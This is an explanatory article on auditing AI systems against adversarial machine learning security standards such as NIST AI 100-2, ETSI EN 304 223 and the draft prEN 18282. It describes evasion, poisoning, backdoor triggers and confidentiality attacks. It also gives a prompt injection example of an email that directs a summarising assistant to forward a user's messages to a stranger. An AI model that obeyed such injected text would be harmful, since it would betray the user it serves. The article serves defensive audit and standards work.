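# Auditing AI systems against adversarial machine learning security standards

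## What attacks are AI security standards meant to stop, and what is an audit?

Adversarial machine learning (AML) is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. A machine learning system is software that learns most of its behaviour from data. To build a spam filter, for example, developers give a program many emails labelled "spam" or "not spam" instead of writing out rules for recognising spam. The program adjusts its internal numbers (called parameters, or weights) until its answers match the labels, and the result is called a model. An attacker who can influence the data, the inputs or the weights can influence what the model does, often without breaking into a computer in the usual sense.

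Security standards now call for the companies that build and run AI systems to guard against adversarial attacks, and an audit checks whether they do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) names and sorts the attacks that researchers have studied most, and describes the known defences, or mitigations, and their limits. It is meant to give other standards a common language. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published it in March 2025 as AI 100-2 and plans to update it every year.

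### The attacks

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and alters an input so that the model gives a wrong or unwanted output. In the usual example, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs and caused an image classifier to misclassify them. In well-known cases, a classifier has classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

Evasion outside the laboratory tends to be cruder than in academic research. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face recognition service that several US states used to verify benefit claimants, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, or used deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. In another case, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 evasion attempts. The attackers had cropped,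 masked or blurred images rather than using the mathematical optimisation common in academic research.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with training data, or with a pre-trained component that others will build on, so that the resulting model misbehaves. Spam filters are an everyday example, because they keep learning from new mail. Around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail in several attempts to shift what its filter counted as spam, so that later malicious messages would get through.

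A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, usually by poisoning, and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, an office door with a face recognition camera might work correctly for staff every day but also open for anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses. Researchers have poisoned face recognition systems using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. An ordinary accuracy test will probably miss the backdoor because the trigger rarely appears in ordinary data. Backdoors in a pre-trained model can also survive fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a narrower task.

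A confidentiality attack recovers training data, model parameters or hidden instructions from a system. Vassilev and colleagues call this "privacy compromise", but note that "confidentiality" is the more common word in traditional cybersecurity. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a rare disease. An attacker who can work out from the model's answers that a neighbour's record was in the training set has learnt the neighbour's diagnosis without seeing the record. Attackers can also target the operator's secrets. In one set of experiments, a small number of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of the hidden instructions for certain combinations of model and dataset.

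Prompt injection is an attack that uses text to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The designer of an application usually gives the model a system prompt, a block of standing instructions in plain language, and the user's text follows in the same stream. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the malicious instructions into the application. For example, a customer of an online shop might write a message that overrides the shop's rules and makes its chatbot give an answer the shop had ruled out. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instructions in material that the model will read. For example, a stranger might send an email with a line that directs an assistant summarising the recipient's inbox to forward other messages to the stranger. The victim of an indirect injection is usually the user, who may have typed nothing unusual.

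### How NIST sorts them

Vassilev and colleagues first separate predictive AI, which assigns a label or number to an input, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Within each type, they sort attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of the system's life when the attack happens.

Attackers' goals come mostly from traditional security. An attacker may want to make the system unusable for others (an availability breakdown), make it produce outputs the attacker wants (an integrity violation), or get restricted information (a privacy compromise). Generative AI adds misuse enablement, where the attacker wants to get around the owner's restrictions on outputs. Capability means what the attacker can control or reach, which may be only an ordinary user's ability to send queries.

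| Attack | Goal | What the attacker needs | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Integrity | Control of the input, or query access | Deployment |
| Poisoning | Availability or integrity | Control of some training data, the model or its source code | Training |
| Backdoor | Mainly integrity | Usually control of training data and of later inputs | Training, then deployment |
| Confidentiality attack | Privacy | Usually query access | Deployment |
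| Direct prompt injection | Any of the four | Query access | Deployment |
| Indirect prompt injection | Availability, integrity or privacy | Control of a document, web page or other resource that the model reads | Deployment |

The table has no column for the attacker's knowledge because the same kind of attack can be made with more or less of it. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the system and has to learn from its answers to queries. There are many gray-box cases in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it because a defence that holds against the best-informed attacker should hold against the others. Black-box attackers can still evade classifiers, and recent techniques for doing so typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

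### Why a patch does not remove the weakness

A programmer can fix an ordinary software bug by rewriting the faulty lines, and everyone who installs the patch is rid of that bug. Most of the weaknesses that Vassilev and colleagues describe have no faulty lines to rewrite, though they do not make this comparison with patching.

Evasion exploits statistical patterns that the model has learned because they work well on normal inputs, some of which have little to do with what a person would look at. Developers can retrain the model on altered inputs with the correct labels, a method called adversarial training. This makes the model more resistant but usually less accurate on clean inputs, and it does not remove the vulnerability as a software patch does. Backdoors have to be found before they can be fixed, and organisations may be unable to check a model's weights for planted flaws the way they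 can often check open-source code.

Prompt injection is possible because instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel, so text that the model should only read can act as a command. SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which outside text runs as a database command, exploits a similar flaw. Developers can train a model to give less weight to text from untrusted sources, and filters can catch some injections, but instructions and data still share a channel.

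Modern cryptography often relies on algorithms formally proven secure under stated conditions, but no such proofs exist for the widely used machine learning algorithms. Defenders adopt most mitigations because they appear to work, but this approach has a poor record. One pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting evasion attacks. Another group circumvented thirteen published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target.

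Vassilev and colleagues single out three defences against evasion that have held up better than others, though all have drawbacks. Adversarial training reduces accuracy and takes more computing time. Randomised smoothing, which takes the model's most likely answer under random noise, can guarantee that small changes to an input will not alter the answer, but typically only for some inputs. Formal verification proves mathematically that a network resists certain changes, but it does not yet scale to large models. Differential privacy protects against data leakage by mathematically limiting how much anyone can learn about a single training record, but it does not stop an attacker from copying the model.

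Since no current mitigation protects fully against every prompt injection technique, designers may do best to assume that injection will sometimes succeed and to restrict what the model can reach or do when it happens. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it, although nobody may be able to find that prompt with reasonable effort. They still consider testing before release worthwhile because it can close off many routes of attack and make an attack take more effort than most attackers would put in, though it cannot show that no route remains.

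### Stating what a test has shown

If no defence is complete, the question "is the system secure?" must be narrowed before anyone can answer it. A threat model does this by stating assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. For a bank's email assistant, it might describe an outsider who wants the assistant to disclose account details, knows nothing about the model's internals, can send emails to customers, and has a week to spend. A defence that stops this attacker may do little against a dishonest employee who can edit the training data.

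The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, under a stated threat model, that achieve the attacker's goal. If testers send the bank's assistant 400 malicious emails and 12 of them work, the rate is 12/400, or 3%. The risk also depends on how many times the attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better. A success rate therefore means little without its threat model and a definition of what counts as one attempt.

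What an auditor can find out also depends on their access. With black-box access, they can only send queries and see the outputs. White-box access extends to the model's internals, such as its weights. Outside-the-box access covers the documents, code, data and staff around the model. The terms "black-box" and "white-box" also describe an attacker's knowledge, which can be confusing because an auditor with black-box access may well have to judge a defence against white-box attackers. People disagree about how much access is enough.

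### What makes something an audit

The general vocabulary of auditing is much older than AI security and comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), partly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it against audit criteria, as quoted in ERA's *Audit*, an entry on the website of the EU's railway agency. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), standard 17000, has a similar definition and treats auditing as one form of conformity assessment, the process of showing that a product, system or organisation meets specified requirements.

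The criteria are the requirements against which the auditor judges the evidence, and ISO/IEC note that somebody must define them before the audit. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the fourth edition of ISO 19011, lists published standards, laws, regulations, and an organisation's own policies and plans as possible sources. An audit against a company's own policy is therefore a real audit, though it may be undemanding. NIST's AI 100-2 is a poor source of criteria by itself because it is voluntary guidance and deliberately makes no recommendation on how much risk is acceptable. An auditor can take the names of the attacks from it, but the requirements for passing have to come from security standards or from law.

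Evidence for an AML requirement could be a test result, a record of where the training data came from, a piece of code or an interview with the engineer who maintains a filter. It has to be relevant to the requirement. A policy that promises tests before each release doesn't show that the company ran them, so the auditor would still want the test logs.

Independence comes in degrees. ISO's minimum is that auditors do not audit anything they are responsible for, which a company's internal audit team can satisfy. An audit by that team is a first-party audit, as is one by a consultant who works on the company's behalf and under its control. In a second-party audit, the auditor has a user's interest in the result, as when a bank audits the supplier of its chatbot. A third-party auditor is independent of the provider and has no such interest. ISO/IEC distinguish independence, which is freedom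 from another's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome, so an auditor could be independent without being impartial.

The conclusion states how far the evidence shows that the object meets the criteria. A finding that it does not meet a requirement is a nonconformity. If the result is favourable, an assessor may issue a statement of conformity, which ISO/IEC call a declaration if it comes from the provider and a certification if it comes from a third party. The statement gives assurance but is not in itself a legal guarantee. Keeping it valid requires repeat assessments, which ISO/IEC call "surveillance", and the issuing body can suspend or withdraw it. These limits on validity matter more than usual for AI security because a new attack can defeat a defence even when the system has not changed.

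The result of auditing the bank's assistant depends on the criteria. Suppose the bank is required to test for indirect prompt injection before each release and record the results. It ran 400 attempts, logged the 12 successes and kept the records, so the auditor finds conformity. If the requirement were instead that no more than 1% of attempts succeed under the same threat model, the auditor would have to report a nonconformity, because 3% succeeded.

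## How does an audit differ from a model evaluation?

The testers who sent 400 malicious emails to the bank's assistant carried out a model evaluation, which measures how a model behaves under set test conditions. Their result was 3%. To decide whether the bank passed, the auditor had to compare that result with the requirement.

Red teaming is an open-ended search for ways to make a system fail, in which testers work as attackers would. An evaluator fixes the test in advance so that results are comparable, whereas a red team changes its approach whenever something looks promising. A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), called red teaming "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), red teams mainly aim for coverage, a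 view of a model's whole "harm surface", but the practice lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the surface a red team searched when it finds nothing.

Certification is a third party's statement that a product or a management system conforms to a standard, and it is often based on an audit. A management system is the set of policies and processes an organisation uses to run part of its work. An assessor may certify a company's management system without attacking any of its models.

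| | Model evaluation | Red teaming | Audit | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | How does the model behave in this test? | How could an attacker make it fail? | Does the evidence show that it meets the criteria? | Will a third party vouch that it meets them? |
| Object examined | Usually a model, sometimes a whole system | A model or whole system | Whatever the scope names, up to the whole organisation | The product, system or organisation on the certificate |
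| Evidence used | Test results | Attacks that worked, and how | Test results, logs, code, documents, interviews | The findings of an audit or other assessment |
| Independence required | None | None, though outsiders often take part | Auditors must not be responsible for what they audit | Third party |
| Form of the result | A measurement | A list of weaknesses, sometimes a success rate | Findings and a conclusion | A statement that the issuer can withdraw |

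Red teaming, evaluations and audits often draw on the same evidence. An evaluator can add a red team's successful attack to a test set, and an auditor can use the evaluator's results. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, cited in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), treats red teaming as one part of the broader testing and validation of AI systems.

People use these words in different ways. *Audit Cards* (2025) applies "audit" to any formalised evaluation of a model or system, meaning one that an organisation carries out systematically. By that definition, the 400-email test was itself an audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) stay closer to ISO's definition, using "verification" for confirming a specific claim and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a system or its operator. An audit may include both, but it has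 to give assurance that information is accurate or that a company meets applicable standards. For developers of the most capable models, they want third parties with deep access to conduct the audit, which is stricter than ISO's general definition. So a company that advertises an "audited" model could mean anything from a benchmark run to an outside examination of the whole firm.

Brundage and colleagues also argue that testing a model in isolation can lead to "abstraction errors", in which an assessor treats one part as if it were the whole. For example, a model might refuse every malicious prompt in a test while dozens of employees can copy its weights from a poorly protected server. The test result would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the company is secure.

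### What a 2% success rate supports

Suppose an AI laboratory announces that only 10 of 500 attack prompts (2%) succeeded against its new assistant.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims that an evaluator might make from a test result. The evaluator can make a descriptive claim straight away, for example that ten of these 500 prompts succeeded against this configuration of the assistant, according to whoever or whatever scored the answers. An inferential claim extends to attacks that nobody tried, for example that about 2% of them would succeed. An evaluative claim, such as "the assistant is secure" or "it is more secure than its rival", adds a judgement about whether the measured quantity captures what people mean by security.

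They use medicine as a comparison. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the old one, the difference between the two groups is a fact. Calling the new treatment superior requires generalizing to other patients and weighing side effects and perhaps cost.

To make the inference possible, Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model by three components, (*s*, *D*, *C*). The success criterion *s* assigns 1 to a successful attack and 0 to any other response. *D* is the distribution of harmful requests that attackers might make, and *C* is the conditions of the attack, such as the attackers' resources and information. Together with a rule for counting successes, these components define an attack success probability, and the measured rate is only an estimate of it. The laboratory's 500 prompts stand in for *D*. An automated judge, often another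 language model, commonly stands in for *s*, and it can be wrong. If the judge recognised only half of the real successes and counted no failures as successes, then 20 prompts actually worked and the true rate for those 500 prompts was 4%, double the measured rate.

The rule for counting successes can affect the reported success rate more than the judge does. If the testers made the 500 prompts by phrasing each of 50 harmful requests in ten ways, laboratories with ten successes could truthfully report that 2% of prompts succeeded, whichever requests the successes came from. The success rate by request would be 2% if all ten came from one request, but 20% if each came from a different request.

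Sample size also limits what can be inferred from an evaluation, especially about rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far one result can shift belief under a fixed testing budget. Kaur found that the eight evaluation suites examined were adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude short for rare, catastrophic ones. If the laboratory's customers fear a failure that one prompt in a million would trigger, a test with 500 prompts gives them almost no evidence about it.

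### What the auditor must still establish

The auditor needs to know what the laboratory is claiming. Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change, whether the cause is an attacker or something ordinary like fog in front of a camera. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness claim as an explicit statement that a named system, model or part of one will keep behaving acceptably. The claim must specify the acceptable behaviour, the conditions, and the criteria for judging the result.

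The claim "Our assistant resists prompt injection" is too vague to meet this definition. The laboratory could instead make a claim that an auditor can check against evidence, such as that version 2.1 of the assistant, with web browsing switched on, will obey injected instructions in no more than 3% of attempts of each type. The claim would define the attacker as an outsider who can type into the chat window or publish web pages but has not seen the system prompt.

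The 2% result is below 3%, but if the testers typed all 500 prompts into the chat window, they tested only direct injection, and the laboratory has no evidence about instructions hidden in web pages. They may also have tested version 2.0, before the developers added browsing. The auditor would have to find out what changed between the versions and whether the old result still applies.

The auditor also needs to know when and why the threshold was set. If the laboratory chose 3% before the test, based on how much harm a successful attack could do, comparing the 2% result with it is a meaningful test. If an employee chose 3% after seeing the 2%, the assistant was almost certain to pass. If nobody set a threshold, the auditor has no basis for reporting either conformity or a nonconformity on the rate.

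The auditor should also consider who ran the test. An auditor can accept evidence from the laboratory's own staff, but should ask whether they had a reason to test the assistant leniently, and whether they ran the test several times and reported the best run. Outsiders usually cannot check this. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. The auditor's independence matters too, and Owotogbe and colleagues want the audit to state who selected and paid the auditor, and whether the auditor had helped to build or run the system.

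Finally, the auditor should ask what the developers did about the ten attacks that worked. Owotogbe and colleagues call for a record of each problem, its status, the action required and the evidence that the action worked, followed by a new test. If the developers blocked those ten prompts word for word, the same 500 prompts would then produce a success rate of 0%, but an attacker might only need to rephrase one of the ten. The auditor would therefore want a retest with new wording.

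The auditor's conclusion might be much narrower than the announcement. The auditor might report that the evidence supports the claim for typed attacks on version 2.0, but that there is no evidence to support it for attacks through web pages or for version 2.1.

### Why start from the claim?

Owotogbe and colleagues argue that an audit should begin with a clearly defined robustness claim rather than with an available test. Before choosing any test, the auditor should define the boundary of the system, its operating conditions, the relevant threats, the access available, and the measures and criteria for the decision. A test supports the conclusion only if its conditions can be traced to the claim.

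A system that withstands one type of change may fail under another, and each testing tool covers only some types. Suppose an office door has a face recognition camera. An auditor with a good tool for blurring and darkening images might run it, find that the camera still recognises staff, and call the door robust. But if the claim was that no outsider can get in with a planted trigger, such as a pair of sunglasses, the auditor has not tested it.

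Starting from the claim has its own weakness, because a company that writes its own claim can make it narrow enough to be sure of passing. Owotogbe and colleagues partly address this by requiring a justification for whatever the audit excludes. Brundage and colleagues go further and say that auditors should be able to define measures and criteria themselves instead of validating the company's choices. A claim also cannot cover an attack that nobody has thought of, so it makes sense to keep red teaming alongside the audit and to revise the claim when a red team finds something new.

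### The requirements study

In a study published in October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues sought to establish what any framework for robustness auditing should contain. They searched three academic databases and Google Scholar for work published from January 2019 to February 2026 and found 2,890 records. After screening and a quality check, they kept 74 studies.

From these they derived 43 "meta-requirements" in 16 categories. Each meta-requirement states what an audit should address but leaves the method open. Sixteen of the requirements concern people and governance, such as who is responsible for a problem and what the auditor may inspect. Another 22 concern audit activities and evidence: testing the model under defined stresses, tracing where data came from, keeping logs, and reassessing after important changes or the discovery of new attack methods. The remaining five concern qualities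 of the audit process, including its cost and its fit with the domain.

They then surveyed practitioners in July and August 2026. They invited 1,720 people found through GitHub and LinkedIn, received 143 responses and kept 128. Each respondent rated all 43 requirements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings were 4 or 5. The researchers classed 41 requirements as strongly supported, meaning that the median rating was at least 4 and at least 75% of respondents agreed with the requirement.

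The two with weaker support still had clear majorities. Of the respondents, 71.88% agreed that stakeholders' involvement should depend on factors such as their exposure to failures and their knowledge, and 73.44% agreed that the audit should assess whether defences built in during training, such as adversarial training, reduce the identified risk. In both cases, more of the remaining respondents were neutral than opposed. One respondent's warning against "a conflation of auditing with engineering" may help explain the doubts about training defences. The developer chooses how to train a model, and the auditor checks whether that choice worked. Independent review only just reached the "strongly supported" class, with 97 of 128 respondents agreeing, one more than the threshold required.

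The researchers added a 44th requirement because two survey respondents pointed out that a system may depend on outside models, data, software or cloud services that the auditor cannot inspect. Under this requirement, auditors must identify such dependencies, assess how their failure or change could affect the system, and state how limited access restricts the conclusion. No respondent rated the requirement, because it was added after the survey.

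The ratings are opinions about what sounds relevant, and many came from people new to the work. About 40% of respondents had less than one year of experience in assessing or auditing robustness, and another 41% had one to three years. Of 128 respondents, 42 (32.81%) listed an activity explicitly labeled as robustness auditing or assessment among those they had taken part in.

People can easily agree that an audit should check data quality or document its limits. The literature search was biased because it required terms such as "practitioner" and "interview" or "survey", so it may have missed technical work on attacks.

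The largest gap, which Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody has yet tried the requirements in real audits. Agreement among practitioners does not show that the requirements make an audit better, or that two auditors using them would reach similar conclusions. Owotogbe and colleagues propose having several auditors assess the same system and comparing the evidence they request, the tests they select and the conclusions they reach. Until someone does this, the requirements are best used to check for omissions when planning an audit.

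### Can an auditor rely on other people's tests?

Owotogbe and colleagues use "robustness audit" to mean an assessment of whether the available evidence supports a claim. An auditor could do this without attacking the system, so the audit might only check paperwork. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise" and acknowledge that auditors at the lower levels of assurance rely more on what the company tells them.

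The worry is serious for adversarial attacks because a bad defence can have good records. The laboratory's log may list all 500 attempts accurately, but a reader may not be able to tell from it whether a more skilled attacker would have done better. Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences that their developers believed were effective.

Tests without agreed criteria cannot settle whether a system is secure. Suppose the auditor runs 500 new attacks and 12 succeed, a rate of 2.4%. Without an agreed threshold and threat model, the laboratory can call this a success and its critics can call it a failure. Auditors were in roughly this position in May 2021. Researchers already had plenty of attacks to run, but *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues) reported that there were no generally accepted standards, criteria, methods or tools for auditing AI. Brundage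 and colleagues also say that audits need a meaningful set of standards to audit against.

Whether an auditor can rely on the laboratory's records depends on the requirement. If the requirement is to test before each release, records can be enough, provided the auditor can check them. ISO's 2018 auditing guidelines, quoted in ERA's *Audit evidence*, required evidence to be verifiable as well as relevant, so the laboratory's word alone would not be enough. If the requirement limits how often attacks succeed, the auditor has much better grounds for a conclusion after rerunning some of the laboratory's attacks and trying new ones.

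An auditor still takes some things on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, of which only the highest allows auditors to rule out significant deception by the company. They judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

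## Which standards can an auditor use, and how precise are they?

An auditor can report a nonconformity only against a requirement, so the wording of the requirement limits what an audit can find. AI security documents differ in how useful they are as audit criteria, even though many of them look similar.

NIST's AI 100-2 is a taxonomy. It gives an auditor names for the attacks but no pass mark.

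Guidance recommends what an organisation should do about the attacks. ISO/IEC 27090, which covers security threats to AI systems, is guidance. It was still a Draft International Standard in May 2026, when CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) cited it. An auditor cannot report a nonconformity merely because a company ignored a recommendation, but can do so if the company has adopted the guidance as policy or promised a customer to follow it.

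Management-system standards mostly set requirements for how an organisation works. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers areas such as policies, responsibilities and risk assessment. A bank that runs the required processes could be certified even if its email assistant follows the instructions in 3% of malicious emails.

Other documents set requirements for the AI system or for the people who build and run it. The AI Security Verification Standard from OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists statements for a tester to check one by one. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of control objectives that a company can use to assess itself or give to an outside assessor. In 2025, NIST began work on control overlays for AI, which select and adapt security controls from the catalogue that US federal agencies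 already use. Any of these can supply audit criteria once a company, customer or regulator adopts it. Their publishers revise them, so the audit contract should name the version.

The rest of this section covers two European documents in detail: a finished standard for AI systems in general, and a draft written to support one paragraph of the EU's AI Act.

### EN 304 223

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), sets minimum security requirements for AI systems that organisations intend to deploy, including generative AI. Wired-Gov, a British public-sector news service, traces the standard to a UK government code of practice and to guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies.

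ETSI (2025) first issued the standard in April 2025 as a technical specification with 13 principles and 72 "trackable" items. National standards bodies then voted to approve it as a full European Standard, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*, and ETSI adopted it in December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standards.

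ETSI assigns each principle to the organisations mainly responsible for it. A developer creates or adapts a model or system, a system operator puts it to use, and a data custodian controls the data it needs. A bank that buys a model for its email assistant is a system operator. If the bank also adapts the model, it is a developer too, and the auditor should check both sets of duties.

The 13 principles contain 72 numbered provisions. In ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a company can ignore every "should" and still conform. The table counts the provisions by their wording and puts the few that contain both words in the "shall" column.

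| Phase | Principle | "Shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of AI security threats and risks | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as functionality and performance | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate the threats and manage the risks | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect the assets | 6 | 1 |
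| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Conduct appropriate testing and evaluation | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Maintain security updates, patches and mitigations | 2 | 2 |
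| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 0 |
| | **Total** | **49** | **23** |

About two-thirds of the provisions contain a requirement ("shall"), but only three of the ten on testing and monitoring (principles 9 and 12) do. An auditor would look in these areas for evidence that a defence works.

Provision 5.1.3-1 contains both a requirement and a recommendation. Developers and operators "shall" analyse threats and manage security risks, but their threat modelling only "should" address attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning. A company could therefore leave poisoning out of its threat analysis and still meet the requirement. None of the 72 provisions names prompt injection, although ETSI's introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks.

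### What an auditor can check as written

Some provisions need little interpretation. Under 5.2.4-1.2, developers must release cryptographic hashes for the model components they make available to others. A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing the file will almost certainly change the string. The auditor can download a component, calculate its hash and compare it with the one the developer released. If the developer released no hash, that is a nonconformity.

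Even here, ETSI does not name a hash function, so a developer could use MD5, which is unsafe because attackers can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. The developer would have released a hash, but the auditor could object that the provision's stated purpose is to let others verify that the components are authentic. A matching hash also does not show what the developer put in the file. If the model already had a backdoor when the developer calculated the hash, every customer would receive the same backdoored model with a correct hash.

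Provision 5.1.2-6 requires developers and operators to grant an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its function. For the bank's assistant, an auditor could list every permission and ask which task needs it. If the assistant only summarises emails but also has permission to send them, the auditor can report a nonconformity without attacking the system. The check also helps against prompt injection, because an assistant that cannot send emails cannot forward them to a stranger.

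The auditor can also check whether a company has published a vulnerability disclosure policy (5.2.2-4), has re-run evaluations on the released models it intends to use (5.2.3-3), and has recorded where its public training data came from (5.2.4-2). For each, the auditor can ask for a document or record and compare it with the facts.

### Requirements with no threshold

Provision 5.1.2-2 is the most relevant to adversarial machine learning and the hardest to audit. It requires developers and operators to design and build their systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", and to cope with unexpected inputs and system failures. ETSI does not specify which attacks, how skilled the attacker is, or how often an attack may succeed.

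Two auditors could disagree about the bank's assistant, which obeyed 12 of 400 malicious emails. One might report a nonconformity because 12 attacks worked. The other might report conformity because 388 failed and the bank had limited what a successful attack could do. Both could defend their reading from the wording. ETSI can hardly have meant to require that no attack ever succeeds, since it warns in provision 5.1.3-4 that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls.

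Provision 5.1.3-1.3 partly addresses this problem by having operators choose controls based on various considerations, including cost, and in line with their "corporate risk tolerance". An auditor could ask the bank what tolerance it had set for successful injections and compare the 3% with it. This would make the requirement checkable, but only against a limit the bank had set for itself.

Provision 5.2.2-2 has a similar gap. It applies to developers who offer outside customers an API, which is an interface that lets other software query the model. These developers must apply controls that mitigate attacks through the API. ETSI gives rate limiting as an example but doesn't specify a limit. A limit of 10,000 queries a day would count as a control, but some black-box evasion attacks need fewer than 1,000 queries.

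ETSI requires developers to ensure that everything they release has gone through security testing (5.2.5-1) and operators to test before deployment (5.2.5-2). It sets no minimum number of attacks and no result that a system has to reach. It says only that companies "should" use independent security testers with relevant skills (5.2.5-2.1), so a company can conform with tests run entirely by its own staff.

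Retesting after a major update is also only a recommendation ("should", 5.4.1-2), but the standard is unclear about whether another provision makes it compulsory. Suppose the laboratory in the previous section released version 2.1 of its assistant without a new test. An auditor could argue that version 2.1 is a released system in its own right, so 5.2.5-1 requires testing. The laboratory might answer that ETSI would then have had no need for a separate recommendation about updates.

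ETSI has two companion documents that could narrow these gaps. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives examples of how to implement the principles, but it is a technical report and adds no requirements. TS 104 216, the conformance guide, covers how to evaluate a system against EN 304 223, but Wired-Gov described it as still in development in January 2026. An auditor in December 2026 should confirm that ETSI has published it before naming it in a contract, and check whether it sets measurable limits or only describes what evidence to collect.

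ETSI (2026) has published TS 104 008, a method for assessing conformity continuously and automatically, because AI systems change too often for occasional audits. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* presents the specification, which the institute helped write, as a way to turn legal requirements into measurable criteria. Checking more often would help with the problem of version 2.1, but it does not by itself determine what attack success rate is acceptable, and an automated audit program needs a numerical threshold even more than a human auditor does.

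### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested to support an EU law. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) explains that, under that act, this means a regulator treats the product as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise. A company may show compliance by other means, but then it has to build the whole argument itself.

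EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but that does not make it harmonised under the AI Act. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), published on 2 December by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, reports that the first AI Act standard to reach the Official Journal was EN 18286, on quality management. ETSI had published EN 304 223 months earlier. A company can offer an audit against EN 304 223 as evidence of good security, but the audit gives it no presumption of conformity with the Act.

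The presumption also covers only the legal requirements that the cited standard addresses. A company that follows EN 18286 is presumed to meet Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality management system. It still has to show that its AI system resists attack, because that duty comes from Article 15.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, those with potentially significant effects on safety, fundamental rights or critical fields such as healthcare and education. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires these systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. It calls for measures against attacks specific to AI "where appropriate", but sets no maximum success rate for attacks. The people who write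 the harmonised standard therefore have to decide how precise the requirement will be.

### The draft standard for Article 15(5)

The draft standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282. CEN-CENELEC, a partnership of two European standards organisations, prepared it at the Commission's request and sent it out for comment in May 2026. According to its cover, it should not be called a European Standard because the text may still change.

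The draft applies to high-risk AI systems, though companies without such systems can use it too. It covers only security problems that come from AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. An auditor who used it alone could therefore miss a poorly protected server.

The contents list arranges the security measures in clause 10 under five threats, which match the list in Article 15(5):

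- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with a pre-trained component;
- adversarial attacks or model evasion;
- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws, which are weaknesses in the model rather than attacks on it.

The draft puts threats to generative AI, including large language models, under a separate heading. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but the contents list does not show what measures it requires against them. Some of its definitions differ from NIST's. For example, the draft counts tampering with documents that a system retrieves during use as data poisoning, whereas NIST places poisoning at the training stage. Two auditors could therefore record the same attack under different names, so the audit report should state whose definitions it uses.

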